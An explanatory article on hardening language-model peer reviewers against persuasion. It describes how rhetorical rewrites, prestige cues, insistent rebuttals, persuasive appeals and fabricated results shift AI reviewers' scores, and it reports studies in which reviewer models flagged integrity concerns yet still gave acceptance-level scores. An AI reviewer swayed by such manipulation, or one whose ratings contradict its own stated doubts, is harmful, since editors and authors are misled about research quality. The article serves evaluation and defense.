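# Defenses that harden language-model reviewers against persuasion

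## How are language-model reviewers persuaded, and what should a defense achieve?

Peer review is the main quality control in scholarly publishing. Researchers in the same field read a manuscript, criticise it and advise an editor or a conference committee on whether to accept it. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of this work. A reviewer model is a language model that reads a research paper and returns a written review, a score or both.

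A language-model reviewer is persuaded when its verdict changes because a paper was reworded or the paper's author insisted, although the evidence is the same. Several of the proposed defenses make the reviewer more suspicious, which can also lead it to reject good work. A defense therefore has to resist persuasion and still let good work through, and most of the measures below are meant to assess the two separately.

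### What a reviewer model receives and returns

In the simplest arrangement, the model receives the paper and a prompt, the written instructions that name the criteria and the rating scale. It returns a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors and a rating, but it cannot rerun the experiments.

The largest deployment to date was at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, where each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that made five passes over each paper, on its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The system had a code interpreter to check mathematics and web search to find related work. It then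 drafted a review, checked the draft for unsubstantiated claims and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

The organisers deliberately left scores and recommendations out of the AI review and did not use it to replace any human reviewer. Of the committee members who answered a voluntary survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. AAAI has kept the arrangement for its 2027 conference, with one "non-decisional" AI review in the first phase.

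*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when human reviewers may use language models as assistants. The study randomised a subset of the 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) between two policies. The conservative policy banned language models. The permissive one allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review, but not for judging the paper. Mean scores under the two policies were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale, and reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer.

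This is not evidence that reviewer models judge as people do, because both policies forbade reviewers to hand their judgment over to a model. In a follow-up survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban still reported using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one disallowed use. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, is running its own trial this year, with reviewers randomly assigned to no help, open-ended help or structured help.

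ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, let its 2026 reviewers write with language models. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) classified 21% of the conference's 75,800 reviews as AI-generated, using labels from a text classifier. Those reviews included ratings, which went to the people who decided which papers to accept.

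### The dispute over their worth

The most favourable evidence for AI reviewers comes from a Harvard study, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). It compared 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same manuscripts. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts well to comment on drafts before they are submitted to a journal. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, preferred the AI review overall in 100% of pairs, and human judges preferred it in 87%, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. The human figure is based on only 30 judgments, from three former journal editors who each judged the same ten pairs, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.

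The AI judge made its overall ranking from the reviews alone, so a review could have won on fluency. But when the judge later had the manuscript too, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, and King and Worthington report that the AI reviews made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. The result looks solid for what it measures, although the paper has not been peer reviewed.

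King and Worthington's study measures the quality of advice, but not whether that advice improved the papers. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to dwell on whether a paper meets a journal's standard, so no acceptance depended on these reviews and the authors had no reason to tailor their papers to a machine. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, calls the study a limited demonstration that AI reviews can help improve papers, and argues that an accountable editor is still needed to decide what to publish. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, is harsher and thinks the paper does not substantiate its headline claims.

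Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews at all. They say automated reviewing must preserve the diversity of expert opinion and must not let authors game it, and they argue that current systems fail both conditions. In their data, AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only at 0.15 with human scores.

Human reviewers have many biases, but these differ from person to person, so a panel partly cancels them out. Language models trained on similar data tend to share biases, so a rewrite that pleases one model tends to please others.

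Part of the disagreement may come from the models, since Baumann and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than Claude Opus 4.8. Most of it comes from the difference between commenting on a draft and giving a verdict. Persuasion is a problem for verdicts, and a model whose verdict an author can sway can still write useful comments.

### Three routes to a changed verdict

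Framing and overclaiming work because a reviewer model takes in much of the evidence through the authors' description of it. Authors can present the same table in the abstract as a breakthrough or as a modest gain. Sometimes the model has only the description. In the *Review Arcade* experiments (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), for example, the models received the papers' tables but only the captions of the figures.

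Researchers isolate the effect of presentation with a content-preserving rewrite, a version of the paper that keeps the same methods and results. Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite 60 ICLR papers, and the reviewer models' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. However, the rewrites may have changed the content too. Hatzel and colleagues object that the instructions did not strictly limit the models to cosmetic changes, and Baumann and colleagues themselves found that some edits were more substantive, mostly invented interpretations that the experiments did not support. A reviewer that rewards an invented interpretation has still failed, but the distinction matters for choosing a defense because checking claims against the tables could expose the invention but would not counter a more confident tone.

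Cues of prestige influence reviewers without changing the paper's claims. King and Worthington list, among the known concerns about AI reviewing, biases learned from human training data that favour authors by institution, seniority or fame. The obvious, long-standing remedy is to remove the names, as both AAAI-26 and rapidPeer did. Some cues survive, since a very large computing budget or many citations to one group's earlier work can point to the authors. Names and affiliations are not evidence for a result, so an editor loses little by deleting them, but a paper's framing can't be deleted with so little loss.

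Authors can also pressure a reviewer model after it has written its review, because many venues let them submit a rebuttal before the decision. A good rebuttal presents new data, an argument or a passage that the reviewer overlooked. An unsupported rebuttal contests the criticism without any of these, and a reviewer model may withdraw a correct objection merely because the author insisted. This opportunity was limited at AAAI-26, where authors could respond to the AI review but people held the discussion that followed.

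King and Worthington suggest a policy that would give authors more opportunity to influence AI reviewers. An author would submit a dossier containing the paper, an AI review generated with the journal's official prompt, and a response to that review. The editor may then commission a second AI review with private prompts. An author with access to the official prompt could test several drafts and submit the one that gets the best review. If the editor's model is given the whole dossier, its input would also include the author's response to the first review.

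Hidden instructions in a manuscript are a different problem because they give the model a covert command instead of changing how the research appears. Most conferences forbid them. Rewriting a paper to sound better breaks no current conference policy, as Baumann and colleagues point out, so conferences cannot rely on a ban in place of a defense.

### Severity, sensitivity and discrimination

Severity is how low a reviewer's scores are on average. Sensitivity to presentation is how much the score differs between two versions of a paper with the same content. Discrimination is how well the reviewer's scores or flags separate sound papers from unsound ones. People can easily mistake severity for discrimination because a harsh reviewer looks rigorous.

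An invented example shows how they differ. Two studies, one sound and one with a fatal flaw in its control group, each have a plain write-up and an assertive one. A reviewer model scores the four papers out of ten. The middle column of the table shows those scores with two points subtracted from each, and the last column shows the scores from a reviewer that ignores presentation.

| | Original scores | Two points off | Presentation ignored |
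|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, plain | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Sound, assertive | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Unsound, plain | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Unsound, assertive | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean score (severity) | 6.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Gap between versions (sensitivity) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sound–unsound pairs in the right order (discrimination) | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

In the original scores, assertive writing adds two points, enough to lift the flawed study above the plain version of the sound one. Subtracting two points from every score makes the reviewer much harsher, but assertive writing still adds two points and the flawed study still ranks higher. The reviewer in the last column is no harsher than the original, yet it gets every pair right.

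A reviewer needs more than insensitivity to wording, since one that gave every paper a 5 would be immune to wording but useless. Hatzel and colleagues compared scores for 984 submissions to a reviewing platform for computational linguistics, where papers get an overall score from 1 to 5. A constant guess of 2.5, which cannot tell any paper from another, missed the average human score by 0.68 points. Six reviewer models, each averaged over five prompts, did worse, missing it by between 0.74 and 1.10 points. Average closeness to human scores therefore mostly measures whether a reviewer is about as severe as humans are.

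Rank correlation depends only on order. To compute Spearman's coefficient, one ranks the papers by score and again by a reference such as expert verdicts, gives tied papers their average rank, and takes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. A coefficient of 1 means the same order, 0 means no linear relation between the ranks, and −1 means the reverse order. If the reference ties the two sound papers at the top and the two unsound ones at the bottom, the original scores give about 0.45. The reduced scores give the same value, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranks. The scores from the reviewer that ignores presentation give 1.

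The share of pairs in the right order is called the AUC (area under the curve), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Baumann and colleagues computed it for 8,015 ICLR papers with final acceptance as the reference, and got 0.822 for averaged human scores and 0.710 for averaged AI scores. Both sets of scores fed into the decisions they were supposed to predict, so the gap may partly reflect whose scores the committee followed. Human verdicts are also an unreliable reference, since Hatzel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.264 between human reviewers of the same paper. Papers with independently established or planted flaws are a better test of defenses.

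### Why a defense needs testing on sound papers

Two rates describe how well a reviewer flags problems. The true-positive rate is the fraction of unsound papers that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of sound papers that it flags. The same definitions apply to single claims or passages.

Suppose that the reviewer in the example flags every paper with a score below 6. With the original scores, it flags only the plainly written unsound paper, so its true-positive rate is one half and its false-alarm rate is zero. After the subtraction, it flags both unsound papers and the plainly written sound one, so the true-positive rate rises to 1 and the false-alarm rate to one half. A researcher who tested this defense only on the assertively written unsound paper would report a complete success, because the reviewer now catches a paper it had missed. The test would not reveal the new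 false alarm on the plainly written sound paper. Lowering the cut-off from 6 to 4 after the subtraction restores the original verdicts, so the reviewer again misses the assertively written unsound paper.

Published tests often measure only how many errors a reviewer catches, and not how often it objects to correct work. Biswas and colleagues ran the AAAI-26 system on 783 papers with planted errors, and it caught 64% of the errors, against 43% for a single prompt. The test included no error-free papers. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports a preprint in which Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors planted in three clinical-trial papers, where human reviewers in a 2008 study had found 27%. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model does not stop looking. A reviewer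 that never stops looking may also raise many objections to things that are correct, and a count of planted errors does not include those objections.

Such objections already seem common. Respondents to the AAAI-26 survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones at identifying technical errors, but also judged them more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Baumann and colleagues cite false-positive rates as high as 35% for current error-detection systems, and want venues to require acceptable rates before deploying any such tool.

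When most papers are sound, even a moderate false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. If 10 papers in 100 are unsound, a reviewer with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20% flags 9 unsound papers and 18 sound ones.

The sound papers used to test a defense should include some that are written assertively. A reviewer that simply marked down confident prose would do well on flawed papers written persuasively, but it would also penalize papers whose evidence justifies their confident tone.

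## Do strict or devil's-advocate instructions reduce persuasion?

The easiest defense to set up is telling the reviewer model to be tougher, which takes a few sentences in the prompt and can be used with any commercial model. An editor can give a strict instruction that makes one reviewer more demanding, for example by reserving high ratings for papers with concrete evidence. The editor can also add a warning to watch for a specific danger, such as fabricated results or persuasive language. A third option is a devil's advocate, a second model or a second role for the same model that argues against the paper or against another reviewer's favourable verdict.

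All three tend to make reviewers more critical. Little evidence so far suggests that any of them makes reviewers harder to persuade, and in some experiments with warnings and opposing critics, reviewers were easier to persuade.

### A strict instruction to one reviewer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, ran the fullest test of a strict instruction. They took 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of average human rating, ranging from very weak papers to some of the best. They removed names, affiliations and identifying links, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each paper along six dimensions of rhetoric, one at a time and in two opposite directions.

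Three of the dimensions concern how strongly the authors make their case. Novelty stance is how assertively they state their claims, scope framing is how widely they apply them, and evidence framing is how much they stress the comparisons that favour their method. The other three are contribution salience (how prominently the text signposts its contributions), technical register (how formal it is) and linguistic complexity (how elaborate its vocabulary and syntax are). A positive rewrite increases the given quality and a negative rewrite reduces it.

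In a simple before-and-after test, a language model that rewrites a paper may change its score just by tidying the prose, whatever the rewrite emphasises. If the same model writes both a positive and a negative version, the tidying affects both, so the gap between their scores mostly reflects the direction of the rhetoric and directly measures sensitivity to presentation.

Five reviewer models (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5) then rated every version under two prompts. The standard prompt followed a conventional conference rubric. The strict prompt added that high ratings need concrete evidence and, as a mild warning about rhetoric, that the reviewer should not reward presentation unless it changes the scientific assessment. The study covers 4,200 manuscripts and more than 42,000 reviews, including some from further experiments with repeated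 rewriting.

The strict prompt lowered the average rating of the rewritten papers by 1.36 points on the ten-point scale, from 6.30 to 4.93, and 95% of papers scored lower. The drop was 2.2 points for Qwen 3.5 Flash, but only about 0.7 for GPT-5.5 and 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 5. The order of the papers changed much less, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 between the two prompts, so the effect so far resembles subtracting a point or two from every score.

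If these instructions only subtracted a fixed amount from every rating, the gap between the positive and negative versions would not change. The table shows that gap in rating points, averaged over both rewriting models and all five reviewers. Each value is the average effect of the positive rewrites minus that of the negative rewrites, calculated from the results of Li and colleagues.

| Dimension | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
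|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | 0.464 | 0.718 |
| Novelty stance | 0.472 | 0.608 |
| Scope framing | 0.419 | 0.432 |
| Contribution salience | 0.110 | 0.176 |
| Technical register | 0.103 | 0.112 |
| Linguistic complexity | 0.039 | −0.017 |

Under the strict prompt, the large gaps at the top of the table stayed the same or grew, whereas a successful defense would have shrunk them. The gap for evidence framing grew by more than half.

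There is not enough evidence to conclude that strict prompts make reviewers easier to persuade. Li and colleagues conclude that strict review does not consistently strengthen or weaken the effect of rewriting. They point out that the average effect of a rewrite barely changed, from +0.003 to +0.020 points, and that reviewers differed in direction. The small change in the average is weak evidence, because the average mixes positive and negative rewrites, which largely cancel. The differences between reviewers are a better reason for caution. With GPT-5.5's rewrites, the gap for evidence framing rose from 0.30 to 1.11 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 0.46 to 0.35 for Qwen 3.5 Flash and hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 5.

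The average gain from positive evidence framing was 0.20 points under the standard prompt (95% interval 0.13 to 0.28) and 0.38 under the strict one (0.29 to 0.47). This was the only combination of dimension and direction for which the two prompts' intervals did not overlap. The safest reading is that the strict prompt did not reduce sensitivity to rhetoric and may have increased it for positive evidence framing.

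Two things could explain an increase, though the study isolates neither. First, a reviewer who must find concrete evidence before giving a high rating may respond well to a paper that puts its favourable comparisons up front. Second, the strict prompt lowers scores, which leaves more room for good presentation to raise them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite rated 104 of the 120 original papers at 8 or above under the standard prompt, but only 49 under the strict one. Li and colleagues found the clearest differences between positive and negative versions in the middle of the scale, and a strict prompt moves papers there.

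Each reviewer scored the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution as well as giving an overall rating, and these scores may help explain why the reviewers didn't follow the instruction to disregard presentation. When a rewrite changed the overall rating, the presentation score usually changed little, while the soundness or contribution score often changed more. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite under the strict prompt, with GPT-5.5's rewrites, changes in the overall rating correlated at 0.80 with changes in the contribution score and at 0.16 with changes in the presentation score. These correlations don't establish causation. But if assertive writing raises a model's assessment of the contribution, an instruction to ignore presentation won't help much, because the writing affects the rating through the contribution score.

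### What the strict prompt costs good papers

The study has no independent verdict on which papers are sound, so it uses human ratings as the benchmark. Under the standard prompt, all five models gave higher scores than the human reviewers, by 0.4 to 2.9 points on average. Under the strict prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still scored 1.7 points above the humans, Qwen 3.5 Flash matched them almost exactly, and the other three scored 0.1 to 0.5 points below them.

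Strict instructions reduce acceptances more than these averages suggest. Li and colleagues treat a rating of 6 or more as a weak accept. The reviewers gave about 74% of the original papers such a rating under the standard prompt and 31.5% under the strict one. By design, a third of the sample had an average human rating of 6 or more, so the strict reviewers accepted roughly the right number of papers, though not necessarily the right ones. The rank correlation between each strict reviewer's ratings and the human averages ranged from 0.40 to 0.62, so the reviewers could still have rejected many good papers and accepted many weak ones.

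Two reviewers ranked papers somewhat more as humans did under the strict prompt. GPT-5.5's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.62, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 0.50 to 0.57. This is the best evidence in favour of strict prompting, since subtracting the same amount from every score would leave the correlation unchanged. However, with 120 papers, differences of this size could be chance, and the correlation fell slightly for Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. An editor who only wants to bring the average rating down to the human level can adjust the scores afterwards.

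A strict prompt can also increase what an author gains by rewriting. In a further experiment, the two language models combined the positive directions of all six dimensions in a single rewrite. Claude Opus 4.8's versions raised the share of weak accepts by 6.5 percentage points under the standard prompt and by 11.2 points under the strict one. After three rounds of rewriting, the gains were 6.8 and 16.9 points. The gains are probably larger under the strict prompt because it leaves more papers just below a weak accept, where a small change is enough to raise them. GPT-5.5's versions gained almost nothing after one round under either prompt, so this risk depends heavily on which model does the rewriting.

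Cautious writing lowered scores under both prompts, so even the strict prompt did not lead reviewers to reward authors for claiming no more than they had shown. A more tentative novelty stance lowered scores by 0.34 points under the standard prompt and 0.37 under the strict one. A narrower framing of scope lowered them by 0.27 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The rewriting models had instructions to preserve methods, reported values and substantive findings, but the automatic checks covered only structural items such as citations, labels and code. Some rewrites may have altered the meaning, as some did in the study by Baumann and colleagues. This makes the absolute size of each gap uncertain, but it affects the comparison between prompts less, because the reviewers judged the same rewrites under both. A more serious limit is that Li and colleagues tried only one strict prompt, on papers from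 one machine-learning conference, and a differently worded instruction might do better.

### A warning to look for fabrication

A more pointed instruction is to check whether the results are real. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers reporting experiments nobody had run. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers as a panel. The researchers first ran the panel on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to set realistic cut-offs for acceptance. One cut-off matched the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%, and a slightly lower one was the score above which a paper had an even chance of acceptance by humans.

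The evidence in these papers is invented, so they are not content-preserving rewrites. The experiment tests whether the reviewer can tell genuine research from a convincing imitation. Without any warning, the panel did badly. Of the papers reporting extraordinary improvements, it accepted 67% at the higher cut-off and 82% at the lower one.

Some model reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but recommended acceptance anyway. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 to find the reviews that raised such concerns, then checked their scores. Depending on how the papers had been fabricated, o3 gave acceptance-level scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged. The range for o4-mini was 50% to 100%, but those percentages are based on only a handful of flagged papers.

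The researchers then tried two prompts with an explicit warning. In the first, they asked for an ordinary review plus a label, either "supported" or "fabrication risk", with quoted lines from the paper as evidence. In the second, they asked only for the label and the evidence. They tested both prompts on 50 real ICLR 2025 submissions and 50 fabricated papers. The table gives the percentage of each group that a model flagged.

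| Model | Review plus detection: fabricated | Review plus detection: real | Detection alone: fabricated | Detection alone: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 81.6% | 44.9% | 98% | 84% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 8% | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 12% |

Only o3 had much success at detecting fabricated papers. When it also had to write a review, it caught about four in five fabricated papers but flagged nearly half of the real ones. When it only had to look for fabrication, it caught almost all of the fabricated papers but flagged 84% of the real ones. The narrower task made o3 much more likely to flag papers but worse at telling the two groups apart, as the difference between its two rates fell from 37 percentage points to 14.

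The other models did worse. In the detection-only test, o4-mini flagged real papers more often than fabricated ones. GPT-4.1 raised few false alarms but missed three quarters of the fabricated papers, and flagged nothing when it also had to write a review.

Half the papers in the test set were fabricated, so a flag was more likely to be correct than it would be where fabrication is rarer. If an editor received 100 papers, 10 of them fabricated, o3 with the combined prompt would catch about 8 of the 10. It would also flag about 40 of the 90 genuine papers, so five flags in six would be wrong. With detection alone, it would catch nearly all 10 but flag about 76 genuine papers, which would save the editor little checking.

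Even correct flags had little effect on the verdicts. After Jiang and colleagues added the detection task to the review, the share of papers for which at least one model raised an integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%. Yet the panel's acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44% at the higher cut-off and from 37% to 58% at the lower one. They conclude that the models' warnings are only weakly connected to their scores. A model that can record its doubts separately may be less likely to reflect them in its rating, but the experiment doesn't test this.

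Jiang and colleagues propose a rule that a flagged paper cannot be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This would stop a model from flagging a paper and then accepting it, but it would also make false alarms far more harmful. At o3's false-alarm rate in the combined task, nearly half of genuine papers would need an override. Jiang and colleagues recognise this danger and say that flags should prompt further checks and never count as accusations. They also worry that false flags could fall disproportionately on people whose writing differs from mainstream academic prose, including non-native English speakers and neurodivergent researchers.

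Newer models have since replaced all three reviewer models, so these rates are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. A newer model might well catch more fabrication with fewer false alarms, but it would still need a low false-alarm rate. If 10 of 100 papers are fabricated, a detector that catches 9 of them must have a false-alarm rate of 10% or less for at least half of its flags to be correct.

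### A warning to ignore persuasive language

A warning against fabrication cannot protect a reviewer from flattering descriptions of real results. The obvious defense against those is an instruction to ignore any attempt at persuasion. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested such an instruction on models that grade solutions to mathematics problems, where wording should not affect the grade.

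They took solutions that contained deliberate errors and added short persuasive appeals without changing the mathematics. They used seven kinds of appeal, including claims that an expert had approved the solution, claims that most people agreed with it, flattery of the grader, and references to the grader's supposed past judgments. All 14 models tested were susceptible to some degree, and the largest score increases were about 8%. Larger models were not reliably more resistant.

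The researchers then told one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, to disregard attempts to raise the score and to grade only the quality of the solution. The warning weakened some appeals, such as those to pity and to consistency with past judgments. It did not work against appeals to the grader's identity as a logical model or reminders of the author's effort.

In a separate test, they asked the model to explain its reasoning step by step before giving a score. This tended to increase the bias, because the model repeated the persuasive language in its justification. That is a problem for peer review, where reviewers have to justify their judgments in writing. A long, careful explanation from a reviewer model may repeat the submission's framing, so it shouldn't be taken as a sign that the model resisted it.

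However, this is weak evidence about warnings. It comes from one fairly small model on one benchmark, where the seven appeals had raised the average score by only 0.1% to 1.8% without the warning, so there was little effect to reduce. Every solution contained an error, so the test also cannot show whether the warning would lower the scores of correct solutions.

Mathematics should have been an easy case. The appeals Hwang and colleagues used were separate sentences with no bearing on the solution, so a grader could in principle skip them. In a research paper, the sentences that report the methods and results also carry the authors' framing, so a reviewer has to read them and judge how far each description goes beyond the evidence. Li and colleagues' strict prompt asked for roughly this kind of judgment, but the reviewers did not become less sensitive to framing.

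### A second model assigned to oppose

Assigning the devil's-advocate role to a separate model seems to avoid some of these problems. One reviewer can be fair while another looks for faults, and a discussion between them should correct the excesses of both. Many automated evaluation systems use some version of this idea, usually called multi-agent debate.

*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined how the discussion affects scores. Six judge models (GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two sizes of Qwen 3.5) scored 600 Korean essays and 700 machine-written summaries of English articles from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the results with human scores.

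In the main arrangement, a strict judge and a lenient judge first scored each text independently. They then exchanged scores and reasons over four rounds and could revise their scores after each one. The final score was the average of the two. The researchers compared this arrangement with a single neutral judge, a strict judge working alone, and a debate between two neutral judges. In another variant, the strict and lenient judges saw each other's reasons but not each other's scores.

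The table shows averages over the six models. Error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared distance from the human score, which gives large misses more weight.

| Arrangement | Essays: mean score | Essays: error | Essays: rank correlation | Summaries: mean score | Summaries: error | Summaries: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 3.49 | – | – | 4.29 | – | – |
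| Single neutral judge | 3.35 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.94 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.973 | 0.499 | 3.67 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Symmetric debate | 3.25 | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.96 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict–lenient debate | 2.90 | 0.935 | 0.424 | 3.83 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Strict–lenient debate, numbers hidden | 2.77 | 1.040 | 0.399 | 3.67 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

On both tasks, the single neutral judge had the smallest error and the highest rank correlation. The strict judge alone gave much lower scores but ranked the texts almost as well. Li and colleagues found the same pattern for papers. An editor could correct most of the strict judge's error by raising its scores. The strict–lenient debate is harder to correct because it lowered the scores and also made the ranking less accurate.

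Song and colleagues found that discussion between a strict and a lenient judge moved the pair towards the strict side. The pair's final average score fell well below the midpoint of the scores each gave when working alone, which is where it would have landed if neither had influenced the other.

The researchers considered whether the judges were anchoring on each other's numbers, as people do when they see a figure before making an estimate. Hiding the numbers left the two judges further apart and lowered their average score to about the level of the strict judge alone. If anchoring were the cause, hiding the numbers should have helped, so the researchers attribute the downward pull mainly to the unequal roles.

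The reasons the judges exchange probably explain much of it. Nearly every text has some faults, so a strict judge can almost always point to a specific one, such as a clumsy sentence or a missing argument. A lenient judge can reply that the fault is minor, but it has no equally specific counterexample, and a model that tries to be reasonable will tend to concede part of the point.

Giving the roles to different models did not remove the problem. When Qwen 3.5 9B was strict and Gemma 3 27B lenient, the error on essays was 1.14; with the roles reversed, it was 0.75. Working alone as a neutral judge, Gemma 3 27B had an error of 0.53. Which model plays the devil's advocate matters, but none of the four combinations the researchers tried did as well as the best single judge.

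Discussion can do some harm even when no judge is told to be harsh, so unequal roles don't explain the whole loss. On essays, two neutral judges who debated ranked the texts less well than one neutral judge, with a correlation of 0.451 against 0.504. This drop is about two thirds of the one in the strict–lenient debate. On summaries, the neutral debate did very little harm.

These results are a good reason to expect a strict voice to lower a research paper's scores on criteria such as significance and clarity. Like the quality of an essay, these are matters on which informed people disagree, and a persistent critic can always find something to say. Other questions have checkable answers, such as whether a table supports a claim or a proof contains a gap. Song and colleagues note that debate has helped language models with factual and mathematical questions, and a devil's advocate who finds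 a real error in a proof ought to win the argument. Their experiment contained no such errors. It also contained no persuasive rewrites, so it measures the harm opposition does but doesn't test whether opposition protects against persuasion.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, come closer to addressing that second question. In their setup, a judge model compares two answers to the same prompt, scores both and picks a winner. A critic, encouraged to reach a different conclusion, then comments on the judgment and gives its own. The judge must consider the criticism but may keep its verdict, and it makes the final decision.

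The researchers ran each comparison twice, once normally and once with a change that should not affect the result. They swapped the order of the answers, padded one answer, added a claim that most people preferred one answer, or asked the models to reason through the task first. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stayed the same. A model that responds only to the quality of the answers would score 1.

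With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 in both roles, consistency fell on all four tests after one round of criticism. On one of the two benchmarks, it dropped from 0.74 to 0.65 for padded answers and from 0.73 to 0.69 for the claim about majority opinion. Two more rounds brought little recovery. The effect varied with the critic. Consistency after swapping the answers fell from 0.77 to 0.59 with DeepSeek-V3 as critic, while the claim about majority opinion had almost the same effect as before the debate when Llama 3.3 70B was the critic.

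Ma and colleagues describe this as amplified bias. Part of it may be instability, because the consistency rate counts every changed verdict, including changes unrelated to the irrelevant cue. A critic that changed the judge's mind at random would also lower the rate. Either is a problem for an editor, because the verdict depends more on things other than the work itself. When the researchers instead had a separate model draw its own conclusion from several independent judgments, the bias was smaller, which suggests that the exchange with the critic caused much of the added bias.

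The strict judge of Song and colleagues always pushed scores down, whereas the critic of Ma and colleagues opposed whichever answer the judge had preferred. A devil's advocate who challenges only favourable verdicts would push in one direction, as the strict judge did. If the first reviewer is reasonably accurate, most of the papers it favours will be sound, so most of the challenges would be to sound papers. Before using such a role, an editor would need to know how often the first reviewer abandons a correct favourable verdict because the critic kept arguing.

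## Does hiding the abstract and the authors' claims help?

Telling a reviewer model to ignore persuasive framing leaves the framing in the paper. An editor can instead remove it before the model sees the paper. The reviewer loses little useful information when names, institutions and statements about the use of AI are removed. It loses more without the abstract, and more still without the lists of contributions, claims of novelty and discussion, because a reviewer uses these to work out what the authors think they have shown.

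Hiding the abstract could plausibly help, but the evidence is indirect. Several experiments show that replacing only the abstract can raise a paper's score. However, a short literature search found no study in which a reviewer model judged the same papers with and without their abstracts, or with and without the authors' claims.

### Names, institutions and AI-use statements

A reviewer who doesn't know who the authors are can't tell whether they have a financial interest in the result or have already published much of it. An editor can check both, so the loss is small.

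In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how prestige cues affect reviewer models. They took 100 papers from ICLR 2025, 25 each from rejected papers, posters, spotlights and talks, and removed everything that could identify the authors. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 scored each paper from 0 to 10. The researchers then repeated the reviews with one sentence added to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The sentence said the paper came from either a world-leading laboratory or a lesser-known institution.

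The favourable cue raised scores by 0.21 points for Gemini 2.5 and 0.29 for GPT 5.1. The unfavourable cue lowered them by 0.85 and 0.59 points, about three times as much on average. The unfavourable cue affected 88% of the papers, including some of the best.

The baseline reviews had no cue at all, so this is close to a direct test of hiding the institution. The size of the effect is less certain, because a sentence in the system prompt is more conspicuous than an affiliation under a title, and a model may treat it as something the operator wants taken into account. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) cites two other audits in which identical manuscripts scored higher with prestigious institutions attached, and one that found no such effect.

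Clues to the authors' identity also remain in the writing. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that language models can pick up signs of authorship that human reviewers can't reliably detect in a short scientific text, when the models are given a few candidate authors from the same specialty. But a model that can identify an author when asked may not do so while reviewing, and an inferred name may sway it less than an explicit label.

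AI-use statements are a newer case. Many venues require authors to say how they used AI, and ICLR has made a section on it mandatory for 2027. Authors don't usually write these statements to impress anyone, but a statement can still change a reviewer's verdict without adding any evidence.

Leysen and colleagues took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 and replaced only the text of the section on AI use. The versions described increasing levels of AI use: none; help with writing, code or research; an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments while the authors reviewed each step; and AI doing all the work. Six reviewers produced 23,652 reviews. Five were language models from Anthropic and Google, and the sixth, Jev, returns a probability for each possible rating instead of text.

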